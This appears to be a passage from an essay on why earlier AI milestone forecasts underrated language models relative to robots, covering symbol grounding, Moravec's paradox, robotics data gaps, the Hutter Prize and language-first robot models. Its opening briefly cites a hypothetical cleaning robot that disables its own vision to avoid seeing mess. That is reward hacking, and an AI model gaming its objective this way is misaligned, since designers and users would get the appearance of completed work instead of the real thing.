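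Other warnings were available. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Olah and colleagues in June 2016, discusses systems that earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted, such as a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it can't see any mess. Companionship was already a business, and Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had millions of users in China by 2015.

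Biology was harder to anticipate in 2016. Even Brundage and colleagues discuss it mainly as a field experienced in handling dangerous research, rather than as an area where AI might help attackers. The warning was much clearer by 2022, when drug researchers reported that an AI model built to avoid toxic molecules had generated 40,000 of them in less than six hours once they reversed its aim. In 2023, the surveys could have included a dated milestone for this risk.

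The omission of learning from the prompt is the easiest to excuse, because early results were poor. When OpenAI tried the approach with GPT-2 in 2019, the model correctly answered only 4% of the questions in one standard test. Brown and colleagues called such results "far inferior to fine-tuning" in the paper where they showed that a larger model could do much better.

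## Why lists built around robots misjudged language models

Robots dominated only some of these lists. The American roadmaps and Brooks's 2018 predictions concentrated on machines that move, much of the Knoxville roadmap assumed a real or virtual body, and one of OpenAI's four goals was a household robot. But only three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were physical, yet its respondents expected robots to fold laundry before computers could write good history essays. So a focus on robots can't be the only reason people underestimated language models.

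### Why language seemed to need a body

*The symbol grounding problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, asks how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer, and not just to the people who read them. Harnad compared the problem to trying to learn Chinese from an all-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, so you could look things up forever without finding out which one means "horse".

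Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that he wanted two kinds of representation: one that preserves the shape of what the senses receive, and one that keeps only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other animals. Once a system had attached the word "horse" to these, it could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". The idea is still standard teaching. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) tells students that text is ungrounded, because people learn the meaning of many words through experience. Its example is the thumbs-up gesture, which people can make with their eyes closed because they know how it feels.

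Brooks came to a similar view by building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he objected to AI programs that reasoned about tidy descriptions of the world that people had prepared. Elephants can't play chess, but they cope with a real, changing environment, and Brooks thought AI should start with that ability. He also argued that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could sense and move than to get from those animals to language and logic, which suggested that the later steps might be fairly simple once the earlier ones were in place. *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) describes how his group at MIT tried to build complete robots on this principle.

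A third argument drew on how children develop. In 1950 Turing suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, and the Knoxville workshop adopted Piaget's stages, which begin with movement. Adams and colleagues complained that systems such as IBM's Watson lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. When a quiz clue asked for the US city whose largest airport is named for a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named for a battle, Watson answered "Toronto" instead of Chicago. They noted that Watson, "having never personally visited" Chicago's two airports, had missed a question any frequent flier could answer.

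Both facts about Chicago's airports are in any encyclopedia, and a language model that has never been to an airport can easily combine them. Watson failed because it used text badly, but in 2012 it was natural to blame its lack of experience.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists had already noticed that different things are hard for machines than for people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract thought is so recent that we are not yet good at it and find it hard.

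Moravec's paradox, taken at face value, implies that a milestone list should put essays and theorems near the front and laundry near the end. Brooks applied half of the paradox in 2018, when he commented beside his entry for a robot that can get around a home that "what is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots". But neither he nor the survey's respondents applied the other half, that things people find hard might come early.

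One reason is that Moravec's examples of tasks that were easy for computers had clear rules. Writing an essay seemed to belong with the toddler's skills, because it takes common sense, which researchers had spent decades trying to write down as rules without much success. Moravec expected that researchers working upwards from perception and movement would eventually supply the knowledge of the world that reasoning programs lacked, and he saw the difficulty of robotics as a reason to start there.

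By 2016 the paradox also looked out of date. Neural networks had quickly improved at recognizing images and speech, which people do effortlessly and Moravec had said was difficult for machines. That November, the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered a rule of thumb in the *Harvard Business Review*: if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. The rule gave no reason to expect AI to write history essays soon, since an essay takes a person hours of thought. It did apply to recognizing a sleeve, which takes an instant, but it was easy to overlook how much more a robot needs in order to fold one.

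### The data gap

A better explanation for the order in which AI systems acquired these skills is that people had already recorded one kind of skill in enormous quantities. Mathematicians and programmers produce text when they prove theorems and fix bugs, but someone who folds a shirt leaves no record of how hard each finger pressed.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model, while the largest comparable robot dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year.

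The first figure is easy to check for text alone. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would take

11,250,000,000,000 ÷ 240 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 89,000 years,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The table compares this with several collections of robot data, counting 8,766 hours as a year.

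| Data | Amount | Years of continuous experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text used for Llama 3 | About 15 trillion tokens | About 89,000 |
| Videos on YouTube | Goldberg's estimate | 35,000 |
| Largest general robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison | His estimate | 1 |
| Robot data that Scale AI collected in 2025 | Over 100,000 hours | 11 |
| Package sorting by Ambi Robotics over four years | Company's figure | 22 |
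| Robot data held by Generalist AI in November 2025 | 270,000 hours | 31 |

The Scale AI figure comes from IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. Ambi's collection is large but narrow, because its robots mostly do one job.

Goldberg joked that at current rates a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. That estimate depends heavily on the rate. Generalist AI said in late 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, which is about 59 years of experience per year. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take 1,700 years. If the pace doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

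Nobody knows whether robots need that much data, and hours are a crude measure of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, or less than two years, but has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have from text. Children also learn to handle objects in that time. The gap therefore exists partly because today's learning methods need far more examples than children do. On Moravec's account, children also inherit much of this ability through evolution.

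Robotics companies have three main ways to get more data, and Goldberg finds problems with each. People can operate a robot by remote control while it records their movements, but this is slow and takes skill. Videos show people cooking and folding laundry, but software can't recover the exact positions of their fingers from a flat picture. Simulations are fast and cheap, and they work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for robots that handle objects. Even a tiny error in the modeled friction matters there, as OpenAI had found with its robot hand.

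The last point fits the results of the 2016 survey surprisingly well. By 2026, robots could run 5 km fast enough to meet one of the survey's three physical tasks, but they still couldn't fold laundry or assemble Lego as required. Respondents had grouped a skill that robots can practice in simulation with two that they mostly can't.

Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are more optimistic than Goldberg about timing. According to The Robot Report, they expect the approach that worked for chatbots to produce robot surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. Until then, he wants companies to combine it with conventional engineering, put robots to work on narrow jobs and learn from the data they gather. He co-founded Ambi, which sells robots of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in this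 approach.

### The costs of having a body

Language models would probably have advanced faster than robots even with equal data. A program that learns by trial and error can run thousands of copies at once, but a robot arm works in real time, wears out and needs somebody to put the objects back. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported running up to 14 arms for two months to collect about 800,000 grasp attempts. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in about three days.

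Physical work also leaves less room for mistakes. If a robot gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent, but the agent can read the error message, undo the change and try again, whereas a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

Ambi's robots suggest the standard customers expect. Dividing the company's 100 million sorted packages by 22 years of operation gives about 500 packages an hour. Goldberg says the robots drop a package a few times an hour, a failure rate below 1%, and a person has to help each time. This is acceptable in a warehouse with staff nearby, but in the home of someone who lives alone, nobody would be there to pick things up. ChatGPT made mistakes far more often when it came out, but people could ignore a bad answer, and many found the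 good ones useful enough to keep asking.

Software is also much easier to distribute than robots. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days because they needed only a web browser. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid-robot company who expects such robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would mean building, delivering and maintaining about 13 million machines. Brooks says no technology has come close to spreading so fast. He allowed for slow adoption, which made his robot predictions more accurate than most but was a poor guide to a product people could try immediately.

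How easily a capability can be distributed and how much error its uses can tolerate help explain both which capabilities came first and which mattered. Even a robot that had learned to fold shirts perfectly in 2022 would not have had a hundred million users by the following spring.

### Two projects that put language first

If the focus on robots caused the lists' mistakes, people who started from language should have predicted language models. Two projects that started from language make it possible to test this. In 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing text, and in 2015, three researchers at Facebook published a plan for building intelligent machines.

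The Hutter Prize pays people who can squeeze a fixed piece of Wikipedia into a smaller file without losing a character. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* describes the contest as "a path to AGI". This sounds odd, but there is a good mathematical reason for it. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only how the text differs from what it expected. With the best coding method, the length of the compressed text in bits is very close to

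Σ log₂(1 / *P*(next symbol | earlier symbols)).

A compression program needs one bit to encode a symbol to which it gave a probability of one half, and about ten bits for a symbol to which it gave a probability of one in a thousand. Apart from its sign and units, the total for a text is the same sum that OpenAI's researchers used to train the first GPT. Mahoney (2006) argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test.

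The organizers also answered the grounding argument in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a question-and-answer page they have updated over the years. The page questions whether a machine needs pictures or touch to understand words. Novels are full of descriptions such as a white house to the right of a tree, so a program with enough text could work out how objects are arranged in space from the way words relate to one another. The page also cites Helen Keller, the blind and deaf writer, as evidence that people can learn a great deal without sight or hearing.

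That was a good account of why language models would work, but the contest's rules kept them out. The organizers count the size of the program as part of the compressed file, so that nobody can win by storing the data in the program. They also limit entrants to one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and ban the graphics chips that AI companies use for training. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, hundreds of times the size of the contest's one-gigabyte file. An entrant can leave the weights out of the compressed file by having the program learn them as it runs, but the organizers say that large transformers are still too slow for this.

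*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that, under the size rule, a model that grows by a terabyte to save 0.01 bits per byte must compress 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset the added size. The essay calls the prize "impeccable in theory, but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws", and finds almost no sign that it influenced mainstream AI. Between 2006 and 2017, contestants reduced the record for the original 100-megabyte file by about a sixth. The eight awards made by September 2024 total less than €40,000.

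The Facebook plan has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, wanted a machine that people could program in ordinary language. They noted that people had written down much of what they know, "from mathematics treatises to cooking books". Their assistant would search the internet, explain homework, help scientists decide how to contribute to cancer research, find bugs in programs and write new ones. In one scene, a man asks it to make sure his elderly mother gets enough exercise, and it suggests she walk to the grocery store. This describes what people now do with AI better than anything in the lists from Knoxville or the roboticists, and it came out seven months before OpenAI's goals.

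Mikolov and colleagues expected the machine to start in a simulated "kindergarten", a world of squares containing walls, apples and pears, and to learn to read ordinary text only later. A scripted teacher would give it orders and a reward of +1 or −1. At first the machine would produce random characters. It would then learn to repeat commands such as "I move", to turn left, to find an apple and eventually to ask for directions.

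The authors mention only "incidentally" that a machine which could read might also learn word meanings from large amounts of text, even though Mikolov had led the work on word2vec, a well-known 2013 method for doing this. They worried that a system with enough examples could appear intelligent by memorizing them. They wanted a model that grew new parts as it learned, and doubted that "a non-growing model with immensely large capacity" would organize itself in the same useful way. GPT-3, released less than five years later, was a very large model that did not grow as it learned.

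The plan ends by calling existing methods "far from adequate" but doesn't say what should replace them. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, published in 2019 after OpenAI had released GPT-2, criticized the plan for lacking concrete suggestions for some critical parts.

Doubts about learning from text were common even among people who worked on language. *Situated language learning*, a 2016 blog post by a researcher and a colleague at OpenAI, proposes a simulated child that can reach food or some other goal only with a parent's help, so that it learns to talk because talking is useful. The post warns against expecting the ability to cooperate through language to "magically emerge" from training a model to predict the next word. Within a year, OpenAI's researchers found that a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews had learned to detect sentiment. Predicting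 ChatGPT from that result would still have required a large extrapolation.

To foresee language models, someone in 2016 had to believe that language could come before a body, that a machine could learn it mainly by reading, and that making the model much larger would keep helping. Many roboticists rejected the first idea. The Facebook researchers accepted it but not the second. The Hutter Prize was based on the first two, but its rules excluded much larger models. Robotics explains why some lists contained so many robots, but people underestimated language models because of a much wider doubt, shared by many machine-learning researchers, about what machines could learn from text.

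### The roboticists' reply

Harnad still holds his earlier view of meaning in *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), an exchange with GPT-4. He admits that ChatGPT's abilities are surprising, but says it doesn't understand, because nothing connects its words directly to the things they refer to. It can define "cat" using other words, which he calls indirect grounding. For Harnad, a definition works only because people have already connected some of the words in it to things they have seen and touched. He suspects that regularities in language itself, visible only in very large amounts of text, help models do so well without that connection.

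Philosophers disagree about this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that Harnad's solution doesn't work and that giving language models senses wouldn't solve the problem either. A milestone list doesn't need to settle the question, since milestones describe what a machine can do. Harnad's 1990 argument was about where meaning comes from, and people went beyond it when they concluded that a machine without senses couldn't write a good essay.

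Brooks makes a narrower case that is harder to dismiss. Since 1991 he has distinguished between being situated and being embodied. A situated system responds to the world as it is now instead of to a description of it, while an embodied system has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A talking robot face that responds to a person's words and expressions is situated but barely embodied. A robot that uses a motion sensor to stop itself spinning when thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. A warehouse cart that avoids people and moves at a light push on its handle is both.

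In January 2026, Brooks argued that companies were training robots as if they were only situated, "just apps with legs and arms". The companies teach robots mainly from camera data, and try to cancel out the forces and momentum that matter when a hand grips something or an elderly person leans on an arm. If he is right, more data of the same kind won't produce a good robot carer. This is a plausible objection to current robotics, but it doesn't support the older idea that language and reasoning have to be built on physical skills.

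His distinction also applies to software agents. A coding agent has no body, but it runs a program, gets the result and responds to it, so it is arguably situated in a computer. Developers found that this kind of practice made models much more capable. Researchers who wanted machines to learn by acting were therefore partly right, but this worked best after the models had been trained on text from a large part of the internet.

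### Language first, then a body

Developers now often build robots by starting with a language model. Google DeepMind showed how in 2023 with RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and then on recordings of robots at work. The researchers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the arm should go to the left, into 256 numbered steps. The model could then write a movement as a short string of numbers, using next-token prediction just as it did to write sentences.

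Because RT-2 had learned from the web, it could follow instructions that its robot recordings didn't cover. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. In scenes with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system that hadn't learned from the web.

Later systems use language more in planning their actions. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, which first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then works out the movements. The company tested it on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing household chores. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web. The robot still made plenty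 of mistakes, but it got further in unfamiliar homes than so little household data would suggest, so borrowing from text and images can close part of Goldberg's gap. In September 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5, a pair of models in which one plans and the other controls the robot's movements. When asked to sort rubbish, the planner can look up the local recycling rules online.

Harnad, Brooks and the Knoxville workshop expected experience of the physical world to give machines the common sense they needed for language. These robots work in nearly the opposite way, with a language model supplying the common sense and the body added last.

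The language model doesn't make the robot dexterous, however. RT-2's researchers reported that training on the web had not taught the robot any new movements, only new ways to use the ones in its recordings. A model can learn from web pages that eggs are fragile without learning how hard a robot hand should squeeze one. In January 2026 Microsoft announced Rho-alpha, a robot model that is based on its Phi family of language and vision models and also uses touch sensing.
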